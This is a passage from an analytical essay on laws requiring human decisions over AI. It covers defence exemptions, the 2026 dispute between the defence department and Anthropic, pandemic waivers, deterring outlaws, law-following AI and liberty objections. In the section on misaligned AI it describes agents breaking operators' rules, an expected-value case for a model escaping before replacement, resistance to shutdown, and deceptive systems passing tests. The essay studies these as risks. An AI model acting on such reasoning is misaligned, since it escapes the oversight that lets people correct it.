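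Governments sometimes copy each other's rules. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact systems. Its companies will have some of the same costs as European ones, so less business will shift between the two because of the rules. But governments can repeal the rules they copy, and Colorado dropped much of its European-style law before the law took effect.

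Leakage may also be smaller than companies predict. In a 2019 paper, Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. This finding is only partly reassuring for a human-decision mandate, because the EU gave manufacturers many of their permits for free and carbon prices were low for most of the period studied. A firm that had to pay for doctors while its foreign rival used AI would get no such help unless the government subsidised the doctors' salaries.

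## National security exemptions and emergency suspensions

Lawmakers often write exceptions into a rule. A carve-out exempts a whole field, such as defence, for as long as the rule lasts. A suspension is supposed to lift the rule only temporarily, such as during a pandemic. Either can free competitors to delegate decisions just when they have the most to gain from it.

### What the carve-outs exempt

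The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies, but the word "exclusively" limits it. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police force's use. According to the Act's preamble, a military system also falls under the Act once someone uses it for a civilian purpose, even temporarily.

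The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Its members also don't have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions. "Related to" covers far more than "exclusively for", and a government could plausibly describe the screening of visa applicants as related to national security.

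South Korea's AI law lets the government decide whether a system it wants to use is exempt. The exemption covers AI developed and used only for national defence or security, which sounds as narrow as the European wording, but a presidential decree specifies which systems qualify.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, regulates its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09. It issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 without changing its core (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard has no formal definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). US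 diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

Lawfare points out that the directive bans no type of weapon, although many people believe it bans fully autonomous ones. The directive requires senior officials to review certain highly autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Outsiders couldn't tell whether no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or the department had waived the review for those that did.

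The definitions can make a waiver unnecessary. A weapon that attacks only a "specific target group" chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the revised directive's extra review requirements but criticised changes to its definitions.

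On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. Since the directive is only a policy, the department can weaken the standard of human judgement without a vote in Congress.

Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the department would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would bar AI from deciding on a nuclear launch, but would not bar it from helping to choose nuclear targets. It also urged the department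 to "maximize uses" of AI. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department is also working to establish a command for autonomous warfare, which the defence secretary proposed two months before the memo.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the department and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, fought over whether a supplier could impose its own limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The department's terms for using Claude had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

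Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also said that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict its values. The department replied that law or military policy already covered both concerns, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose but would not give a company a veto over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supported the department, arguing that such a veto creates operational uncertainty.

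The department reasonably argued that elected governments should decide how armies fight and that commanders need to know in advance what they can use. But a department can change or waive its own policy, so the policy offered less assurance than a contract. The contract had a weakness too, because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

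On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

Two courts then reached different results because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for public criticism. A week later a senior official said Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington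 upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reports that the vote was 2–1 and that Anthropic petitioned the court on 13 October. In late November Morse expected the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic would still face the competitive penalty even if it won completely in court. The California judge noted that the department was free to choose its suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many others that never raised such concerns. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would remove the penalty, but the president, whose administration objected to the limits, would normally have to sign it.

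### What happened to pandemic waivers

In March 2020 the US agency that regulates trucking suspended the limits on drivers' hours nationwide for trucks carrying medical supplies, food and other emergency goods. It extended the suspension more than ten times before letting it end in October 2022, 31 months later.

Deaths in crashes involving large trucks rose by about 17% in 2021, but all traffic deaths rose by about 10% that year and many trucks weren't using the waiver, so the increase doesn't show that the waiver was dangerous. Companies didn't have to report using it for roughly the first year and a half, so researchers would struggle to compare trucks that used it with trucks that didn't. In 2023 the agency shortened the automatic exemption that follows a governor's emergency declaration from 30 days to 14.

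California requires at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. During the surge of December 2020, it granted hospitals waivers to assign three patients to each nurse, and it withdrew most of them the following February. A 2002 study by Linda Aiken and colleagues linked each additional patient per nurse to 7% higher odds of death after surgery, but it compared hospitals in normal times. The effect of the waivers would be hard to separate from that of the virus.

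The federal agency that runs Medicare let nursing homes employ aides who hadn't completed the usual training. In April 2022 it announced that it would end this waiver. Inspectors had found pressure sores, weight loss and depression among residents, and the agency feared that the waiver had contributed. Some homes got extra time because there weren't enough places for aides to train and take their tests.

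Another Medicare waiver, introduced during the pandemic, let doctors who previously had to be nearby supervise certain services by video. The agency kept extending the waiver and made it permanent for most of these services from 2026.

Four cases are too few to show how often temporary waivers become permanent, but it seems to matter whether anyone pushes to end them. California's nurses had a union that fought the waivers. Hardly anyone had a strong interest in bringing the supervising doctor back into the building, and video saved time for everyone involved. Waivers of a rule requiring human decisions would probably be more like the video case, since a company that has installed AI during an emergency will want to keep using it.

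### Do exceptions defeat the rule?

Armed forces have more to gain from delegation than most firms do, so a carve-out for defence exempts the competitors under the most pressure.

A military exemption can also weaken the rule for everyone else. Satellite navigation and the internet both grew out of American military projects before civilians adopted them. If military research improved AI, it would raise the absolute cost c in the two-firm game. A civilian rule would then be worth less, and firms would gain more by breaking it, even if no civilian firm were exempt.

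This second argument is weaker for current AI than the history suggests. NSPM-11 directs agencies to adapt commercial models, and Claude was a commercial product before the department used it. Much of the technology now moves from civilian companies to the military, so c would probably keep rising even if no army were exempt.

Defenders of exemptions reply that no state would accept the rule without them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, so the AI Act could hardly have covered it. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also failed to produce binding limits, which supports the defenders' argument.

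But states have accepted some rules that allow no exceptions. The UN Convention against Torture allows none, even in war, and more than 170 states have joined it. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of chemical weapons under any circumstances, though a member can withdraw with 90 days' notice. Some members of each treaty have broken it. Still, the treaties show that states will sign such a rule when they expect to gain little from the banned practice, or at least don't want to defend it in public.

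A law could exempt only the defence decisions that must be made in seconds and still require a person to make the others. An air defence crew may have seconds to act, but an army that dismisses a soldier or rejects a medical claim has as much time as a civilian employer.

### How to limit exceptions

An exception with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it, but renewal can become routine. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. Parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a simple majority, but each later extension needs 60% of its members and lasts at most three months.

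A state that suspends rights under the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights must tell the other members which rights it has suspended and why. NSPM-11 has a weaker reporting rule for contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency may keep such a contract under a waiver of up to one year, but its head must report the waiver within 30 days to two presidential advisers, not to Congress or the public. A government could publish the number and length of its weapons waivers without revealing which weapons they cover.

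Courts and legislatures can review emergency measures, but judges tend to defer to the government during an emergency, and legislatures can be passive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that when the appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation in April 2026, it was reluctant to take on "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtained AI during an active conflict. Under a 1976 law, Congress must consider every six months whether to end each national emergency, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades.

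None of these limits guarantees that people will still be available to make the decisions when the exception ends. That requires a duty to start restoring human staff while the rule is still suspended.

### When the staff are gone

Suppose a government suspends a rule that only doctors may refuse insurance claims. In the two-firm game with c = 4, a firm that keeps its staff through a one-year suspension gives up 3. If rebuilding the staff later would cost 5, the firm should keep them only if it thinks the rule has more than a 60% chance of returning. When c is 5.5, the threshold is 90%. When c is 7, the firm dismisses them even if it is certain the rule will return. Each extension makes firms doubt more that the rule will return, so those that have waited start to dismiss staff too.

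An insurer that had 200 doctors reviewing claims, at $400,000 a year each, might keep only a few while the rule is suspended. By the end of the emergency, the others would have retired or found other work. If each experienced doctor can train two new ones a year, the time needed to rebuild the staff would depend on how many stayed.

| Doctors kept during the suspension | Yearly cost | Time to get back to 200 |
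|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4 million | 3 years |
| 25 | $10 million | 2 years |
| 70 | $28 million | 1 year |
| 200 | $80 million | None |

A law could require every insurer to keep at least an eighth of its doctors (25 here) and give it two years to replace the rest. Because the rule would apply to all insurers, none would lose business to a rival that kept no doctors. The 25 should continue to decide a random sample of real claims. That would keep them in practice and let the regulator compare their decisions with the AI's, a comparison that the truckers' waiver made almost impossible.

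When the rule returns, 25 doctors can review only an eighth of the refusals that 200 could. The insurer can still obey the law by paying the claims the doctors don't have time to review, since the rule applies only to refusals. Patients don't suffer from the shortage, and the insurer has a strong reason to hire quickly.

A hospital that needs doctors to read scans has no such alternative, because unread scans don't help patients. The regulator would almost have to extend the suspension. Air traffic control had a milder version of this problem after the Federal Aviation Administration closed its training academy for several months in 2020 and reopened it with smaller classes. Controllers can take three years to qualify, and many American facilities, some of them understaffed before the pandemic, were still short of controllers years later.

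## Misaligned AI and actors who ignore the law

Armies and intelligence agencies get exemptions from the governments that control them, but other actors simply ignore the rule. If those who obey a mandate wait for people to decide, while those who ignore the law let AI decide at once, the rule may give an advantage to the worst competitors.

Criminals, hostile governments and misaligned AI systems could all gain by ignoring these rules, but some are harder to deter than others. Criminals can lose their savings and freedom, so the police can deter them by catching enough of them. No court can jail a hostile government, but its leaders want to stay in power, and other states can freeze its assets or threaten to strike back. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, may have nothing that anyone could take away.

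In 2026, AI agents deployed by companies broke their operators' rules on several occasions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible way to make them safe, but society hasn't rejected them.

The objection matters where outlaws and law-abiding actors compete for the same thing, such as control of a computer network, territory or the most capable AI. It doesn't affect a mandate for doctors to review insurance claims, for example, because a gang that lets AI run its frauds takes no customers from an insurer that pays for those reviews.

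### What a threat needs to work

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that an agent has no body to lock up and can copy its information elsewhere. Each new agent also starts from scratch, so it learns nothing from the punishment of earlier ones. A developer can retrain the underlying model after an offence, which may change every later copy, but this is repair rather than deterrence, since it would work equally well on a system that had no fear of punishment.

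*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that a system can respond to incentives without having feelings, as long as it behaves in ways that tend to bring about some result. For example, an agent that needs money to reach its goal may avoid actions that lead to fines. Somebody still has to identify which AI system committed the offence, and the paper proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", to make that possible.

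A threat can deter an AI system only if the system's goal depends on something others can take away, the system foresees the penalty, and the authorities can identify it and reach all its copies. The system also needs something to gain by obeying. Suppose a system will be replaced next month whatever it does. It has a 1% chance of escaping if it tries, and it values escape at 100. Trying then has an expected value of 1, and waiting has a value of 0. A threat to delete the system changes nothing, because it faces deletion anyway. If good behaviour gave it a 5% chance of an equally good result, waiting would be worth 5 and it would do better to obey. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites philosopher Toby Ord's similar point that a model facing replacement might rebel at the first slim chance of success instead of waiting until it was sure to win.

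Building AI that has more to lose would let courts threaten it, but would also make it harder to control. "Governing AI Agents" warns that an agent with its own money would have conflicts of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Deterrence looks more promising when it targets the system's owners, if it has any.

### AI that obeys the law

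In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever the benefit to the principal outweighs the risk of getting caught. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, which assumes that human agents are accountable for offences they commit on someone else's behalf.

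In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under US law, the prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, there would be no person to sue, and the state itself might be immune. A human official can also refuse an illegal order out of fear of prison or a lawsuit, whereas an AI henchman considers only the trouble its principal might get into.

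Law-following AI could make a mandate for human decisions much easier to enforce. For example, an insurer's system would refuse to send a denial letter unless a doctor had properly considered the claim. Because the system handles the files, it would have a record of whether the doctor had opened them, and patients never see that record. The mandate would also avoid a common difficulty in applying criminal law to AI, which is that many offences depend on intent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests preventing AI from carrying out the forbidden acts, whatever its state of mind. A rule that reserves a decision for a person fits this approach, because the AI breaks it simply by making the decision.

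But an insurer that bought law-following AI would have to pay doctors, while a rival with an AI henchman could keep sending letters. O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for henchmen, so law-following AI would also need a rule that binds everyone. They suggest testing agents before deployment in high-stakes roles, especially in government. Courts could cancel contracts that a henchman had talked someone into, and chips could be designed not to run uncertified agents. They are unsure how much to require of private companies, since requiring approval could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

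A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably obey any set of rules, as the proposal acknowledges. Choosing the law doesn't solve that, and a deceptive system might pass the test and misbehave later. Existing law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI's speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get around market manipulation rules written for human traders.

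O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that scholars disagreed about whether the threat of lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI. Sceptics pointed out that insurers would pay many of the claims, and that cyber insurance seems to have done little to improve policyholders' security. Few participants disputed that lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

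Criminals and hostile states would simply not use law-following AI. Of these proposals, only the restrictions on chips would do much to hinder them.

### Stopping a minority without copying it

A mandate makes it illegal for firms that obey the law to copy some of an outlaw's methods, which undermines the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano briefly addressed this kind of problem at the end of his 2019 post on that assumption. He argued that a large coalition doesn't have to copy a minority that is doing something bad because it can stop the minority instead, just as police can stop bank robbers without robbing banks. On this view, law-abiding firms can safely be slower than outlaws as long as somebody stops the outlaws in time.

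Time matters because a small advantage in growth compounds. An outlaw that starts with 1% of the world's resources and doubles them every year would take about 13 years to overtake a majority that doubles its own every two years. After three years, the outlaw would still have less than 3% of the total.

The majority therefore has to detect the outlaw early and control something the outlaw needs. Computing power is the best candidate. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI chips are easy to detect, count and withhold, and that their supply chain is concentrated. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international body and individual states both monitor computing power. The body could cut off the computers and models it controls, while states could use collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervene alone.

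Restricting access to computing power would work best against a gang that rents its computers, since the owner can cut off access. A state that makes its own chips or an AI system running on stolen computers would be much harder to stop. More efficient training methods would also let outlaws do more with fewer chips, which is one reason the proposal would adjust its limits over time.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted in 2022 that well-behaved AI could stay more powerful than out-of-control AI. In a passage from his introduction to brain-like AI that Max Ra quoted in a comment, he listed advantages that out-of-control systems would have. They could steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and they wouldn't have to coordinate many human actors with different aims. Theft undermines control of computing power, lies make detection harder,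 and the need to coordinate slows the defenders down.

Defenders have advantages too. "AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world" mentions legal access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Most of Byrnes's list would also apply without a mandate for human decisions. Laws against theft put honest people at a disadvantage to thieves, but nobody proposes to repeal them for that reason. His argument is a good reason to have strong defenders, but a weaker reason to let insurers automate their refusals.

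The same post's "single domain theorem" is that if an attacker can take over by winning in one field, defences in the others don't help. This is true almost by definition, but it means the majority's size may not protect it. Defenders who stop 99% of attacks have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Three independent layers that each stop 90% would reduce that chance to about 10%. But if all three relied on the same AI model, they might miss the same attacks.

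### Ten minutes in a cyber attack

Suppose an AI intruder in a company's network doubles the number of computers it controls every minute. Defensive software that isolates the first computer within ten seconds stops the intruder from spreading. If a person has to approve that step and takes ten minutes, the intruder controls 1,024 computers by then. A human intruder who needed an hour for each computer would gain almost nothing from the same delay. The harm from waiting for human approval therefore grows with the attacker's speed, and a rule that requires human decisions from everyone can't remove it, because the attacker won't obey the rule.

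A mandate that requires a human decision at every step weakens the people who enforce the law, but exempting them frees some of the most powerful AI systems from human control. A system that can shut down any computer on a national network to stop an attack could also do so for an ambitious politician or to pursue a goal of its own.

Governments may have little choice but to use such systems. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people without AI assistance will eventually be unable to judge what advanced AI is doing, so trusted AI may have to monitor untrusted AI. Governments will also feel pressure from foreign competitors that adopt AI agents without hesitation.

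A better mandate would depend on how easily people can undo a decision. It could let software immediately disconnect up to 50 computers on its owner's network, for up to an hour, but require a person's approval to disconnect more. In a hospital with 5,000 computers, a faulty defence system could then disconnect at most 1% of them without approval. Computers that run ventilators would need separate rules, since an hour's interruption could kill a patient. The limits should also be enforced by something the defensive AI can't change.

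The limit of 50 would delay the software's response if it detected the intruder late. After six minutes, 64 computers would already be infected, and that number would keep doubling while the software waited for a person. The company could reduce that risk by keeping someone on duty who can respond within a minute, which is much cheaper than having people approve every step.

A person should still decide whether to break into the attacker's own computers. A mistake could harm an innocent owner or start a conflict with another country, and neither is easy to reverse. Existing law already restricts some of these break-ins. "AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world" notes that a private security company has few legal options outside its client's systems. The police can act only after someone breaks the law, and only on their own territory. An army can act abroad, but the other country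 may treat that as an act of war.

Not every defence needs this speed. The post rates biology as a field that strongly favours attackers, but developing and producing a vaccine takes far longer than a human decision to approve it. The case for letting machines act first is strongest for cyber attacks and incoming missiles, and it shouldn't be used to justify removing people from security work in general.

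### Rivals that want only growth

Carlsmith's "locusts" want only to grow, so unlike two countries tired of an arms race, they would never agree to stop. Threats might still deter them, since a locust that expected to lose a war could grow more by avoiding it. But the majority would have to keep up the threat indefinitely, and Carlsmith points out that locusts would be happy to join an arms race.

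How much that matters depends on whether defence is easier than attack. People often tell Carlsmith they are confident that defence is easier in space, and their confidence surprises him. A commenter on his talk put the chance at perhaps 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. The 80% is a personal judgement, and the 20% also assumes that locusts would take nearly everything if attack is easier and almost nothing if it isn't. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the commenter also wanted serious precautions if defence turned out to be hard, or while nobody was sure.

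Great distances would help slow decision-makers somewhat. A ship that left the nearest star at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 16 days after the light from its launch, so people would have time to meet before it arrived. Slow decision-makers would do worse in a race to claim empty territory. The commenter worried that people who wanted to reflect before launching space probes would fall behind those who didn't.

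### How large an outlaw a mandate can survive

The answer depends on the outlaw's resources and on which decisions the mandate covers.

| Outlaw | What could stop it | What the mandate would need |
|---|---|---|
| A gang, or an escaped AI system with few computers | Police and network owners with fast defensive software | Permission for defenders to act first within set limits |
| A small state or an AI system with a few percent of the world's computing power | A coalition that can detect it early and cut off its chips | The same permission, and no large delays in defence research |
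| A great power, or an AI system nearly as strong as everyone else combined | Possibly nothing, though a great power might agree to limits | No significant effect on the balance of power |

Even a fairly broad mandate should survive against the smallest outlaws, because the majority can tolerate being less efficient. It probably survives against the middle group if the coalition acts early, but a shared rule that slowed everyone's defence research could use up the time the coalition has. A mandate covering most of the economy would be dangerous against the largest outlaws, since it could slow the majority's growth for years.

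Rules requiring human decisions about dismissals, insurance claims or songs on the radio would survive even then. If a country spent 0.1% of its income on human reviewers, a rival great power that didn't would gain very little advantage. An AI system capable of defeating that country could almost certainly still defeat it if its insurers stopped using doctors to review claims.

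## The objection from liberty

Many law-abiding people would rather delegate their decisions to AI, and the objection from liberty applies to them even though criminals who ignore a mandate have no right to be left alone. For example, a self-employed plumber might want an AI system to set her prices, choose her suppliers and decide which jobs to accept, because she dislikes that work and the AI does it better. A mandate would make her do it herself so that other plumbers could keep doing it without losing customers to her.

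Her objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competent adults may run their own affairs as long as they don't harm others.
2. Choosing someone to act for them is part of running their affairs.
3. An AI system can be that someone.
4. So a law against delegation needs a better justification than protecting the person who delegates.

The first premise comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The second has a few exceptions even when one human acts for another; a juror, for example, can't send a friend to the trial instead. The third is the easiest to attack. Human agents owe a duty of loyalty to the person they represent and can be sued for breaching it, whereas an AI travel assistant may favour hotels that pay its maker a commission. But human agents take commissions too, and the usual remedy is to require them to disclose the commissions, not to ban agents.

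Mill thought liberty did not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because that would give up the freedom that justified letting a person choose. The plumber's arrangement is easy to defend because she can switch off her AI tomorrow, but it would be harder to defend if she had forgotten how to price a job.

### Whose decision it is

The objection is strongest when people delegate decisions about themselves, and few mandates restrict this. One exception is an Illinois law of August 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy. The law fines whoever offers the therapy up to $10,000, but it also takes away the choice of a person who would have preferred a chatbot therapist.

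Most existing mandates concern decisions about other people, such as an insurer refusing a patient's claim, an employer dismissing a driver, or an army attacking a truck. These organizations' freedom to run their own affairs doesn't settle how they may treat someone else, so the first premise gives them little support. The patient might still want AI to decide, and the European rule on automated decisions allows this through an exception for explicit consent.

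A voter may ask an AI how to vote, but nobody has a private right to give an AI control of a shared institution such as a court or a parliament.

The plumber's case is awkward because it belongs to the first group but still affects her rivals. The argument for a collective mandate depends on that effect.

### The minority who would rather delegate

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin discussed Mill's nine-hour day in his essay "Paternalism" (1972). He defined paternalism roughly as restricting people's liberty for reasons that refer only to their own good. If workers all want shorter hours but can't get them individually, a law that shortens everyone's hours doesn't fit this definition, because it gives effect to the workers' own judgement.

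That answers the objection only for people who want the rule, and the plumber doesn't. Joel Feinberg discussed dissenting minorities in *Harm to Self* (1986). He argued that if most of the people bound by a rule approve of it, and lawmakers adopt it for the majority's sake, its purpose isn't paternalistic and the restriction on the minority is a by-product.

This answers one objection to the rule but raises another, because the plumber is now bound for the benefit of other plumbers. Mill wouldn't have accepted the reply that she harms them by taking their customers. In *On Liberty* he wrote that disappointed competitors have no right to be spared their losses unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A supporter of the mandate therefore has to argue that what the majority gains is worth what the minority gives up, and that depends on how many people are on each side.

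The two-firm game gives a rough answer. Suppose willing firms value human involvement at 6 and unwilling ones at 1, and all of them would delegate without a rule. When c is 4, each willing firm gains 2 from the rule and each unwilling one loses 3, so total gains exceed total losses only if more than 60% of firms are willing. When c is 5.5, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 4.5, and the share has to exceed 90%, so a bare majority isn't enough in either case.

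Adding up gains and losses also hides how unequal the losses can be. A plumber with severe dyslexia may be able to run a business only because AI handles the written work, and she would lose far more than 3.

A rule might be able to exempt the minority. In the earlier example with eleven firms and c = 4, it could exempt three unwilling firms and still benefit the other eight. But the three would get 4 each, far more than the eight, so willing firms would soon claim to be unwilling. An exemption fee of 4 would remove that temptation. When c reaches 5.5, the rule needs all eleven firms, so it cannot exempt any.

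### Bakers' hours

American courts argued over a similar question for three decades. New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 said that no bakery employee could be "required or permitted" to work more than ten hours a day or sixty a week. Because of the word "permitted", a baker couldn't agree to work longer. Joseph Lochner, who owned a bakery in Utica, was fined $50 for a second offence and appealed.

In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice Rufus Peckham wrote that bakers could look after themselves and were "in no sense wards of the State". He saw no reasonable health grounds for the limit. Justice John Harlan, dissenting, cited evidence that flour dust damaged bakers' lungs. He also suggested that legislators may have thought bakers had to accept whatever hours their employers set, which is similar but not identical to Mill's argument. Justice Oliver Wendell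 Holmes objected that the Constitution didn't enact any particular economic theory.

The Court upheld a ten-hour day for Oregon factory workers in 1917 without mentioning *Lochner*. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), it upheld a minimum wage for women and pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention freedom of contract. The closest precedent for a human-decision mandate is probably *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955). Oklahoma had barred opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription from an optometrist or ophthalmologist, even to replace broken ones. The Court thought the law might be needlessly wasteful, but left that for legislators to judge.

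The old doctrine of liberty of contract would therefore be unlikely to stop a state from requiring that a doctor decide insurance claims. Whether legislators should pass such a law is a separate question. The legal historian David Bernstein has argued that the bakery law had the support of larger, unionised bakeries whose rivals were small shops run by immigrants. If he is right, the minority who did not want the law were also the weaker competitors.

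### The right to compute

Some American legislators want to protect the use of computers more strongly than the Supreme Court protects freedom of contract. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires state and local restrictions on the lawful use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Supporters like this approach because the government has to justify a restriction before citizens have to justify a technology, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. ALEC, the American Legislative Exchange Council, is a conservative group that drafts model bills for states.

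Suppose a Montana city banned landlords from rejecting tenants by software alone. The Act's broad definition of computational resources would cover the landlord's software. The city would have to show an interest "of the highest order" that no less restrictive measure could achieve, and a landlord could reply that a right to human review on request would be enough. The Act lists four examples of such interests, including fraud and harmful deepfakes. Human decision-making isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive.

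The Act is narrower than its name suggests. It does not affect federal law. It protects only "lawful purposes", so a court might hold that it does not protect using software in a decision that another state law reserves for a person. The legislature can also pass an exception, unless judges agree that the state constitution already contained the right.

Before passing the bill, the Montana Legislature dropped a weak requirement for human involvement. An earlier draft required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI, but the final version requires only a risk management policy, written after deployment.

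Uncertainty about Montana's Right to Compute Act may restrain local governments more than the Act's wording does. When a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require a two-thirds vote of county residents for such projects. The chair of the county commission said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

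Support Democracy's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* lists similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of them based on ALEC's model. The New Hampshire bill passed the House in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026) records that a proposal to put the right to compute in the state's constitution also failed.

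### What a mandate costs the people it protects

A mandate can also harm people who never asked to delegate anything. Suppose a benefits office decides 50,000 disability claims a year. Its officials take three months to decide a claim and get 10% wrong, while an AI system would take less than a day and get 6% wrong. Requiring officials to decide would cause 2,000 extra wrong decisions a year and make claimants wait months longer. These numbers are invented, but experiments have found tasks in which AI alone does better than people with AI advice. If the rule required human decisions only for refusals, the AI system could approve claims itself, and most deserving claimants could have their money the next day.

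The comparison is worse for the mandate where no professional is available. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks reported that their symptoms fell by about half, much more than in a group on a waiting list. Staff watched the conversations for emergencies. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a therapist, but the waiting list is the right comparison for someone who can't get a therapist.

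One reply to this objection is that people have a claim to be judged by another human. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant, but an AI system couldn't, however accurate it is. The legal scholar Aziz Huq was unconvinced, concluding in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020) that people would often be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

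People may want a human judge partly because they want a hearing. In experiments published in 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that participants considered human judges fairer than AI ones, but that the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave reasons people could follow.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument seems strong for prison but rather weak for a $350 blood test. It also doesn't support hollow compliance, since a doctor who never opens the file isn't judging anyone. And if the claim belongs to the person judged, that person should be able to give it up for a faster or more accurate answer, which fits a right better than a mandate.

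### The argument among AI leaders

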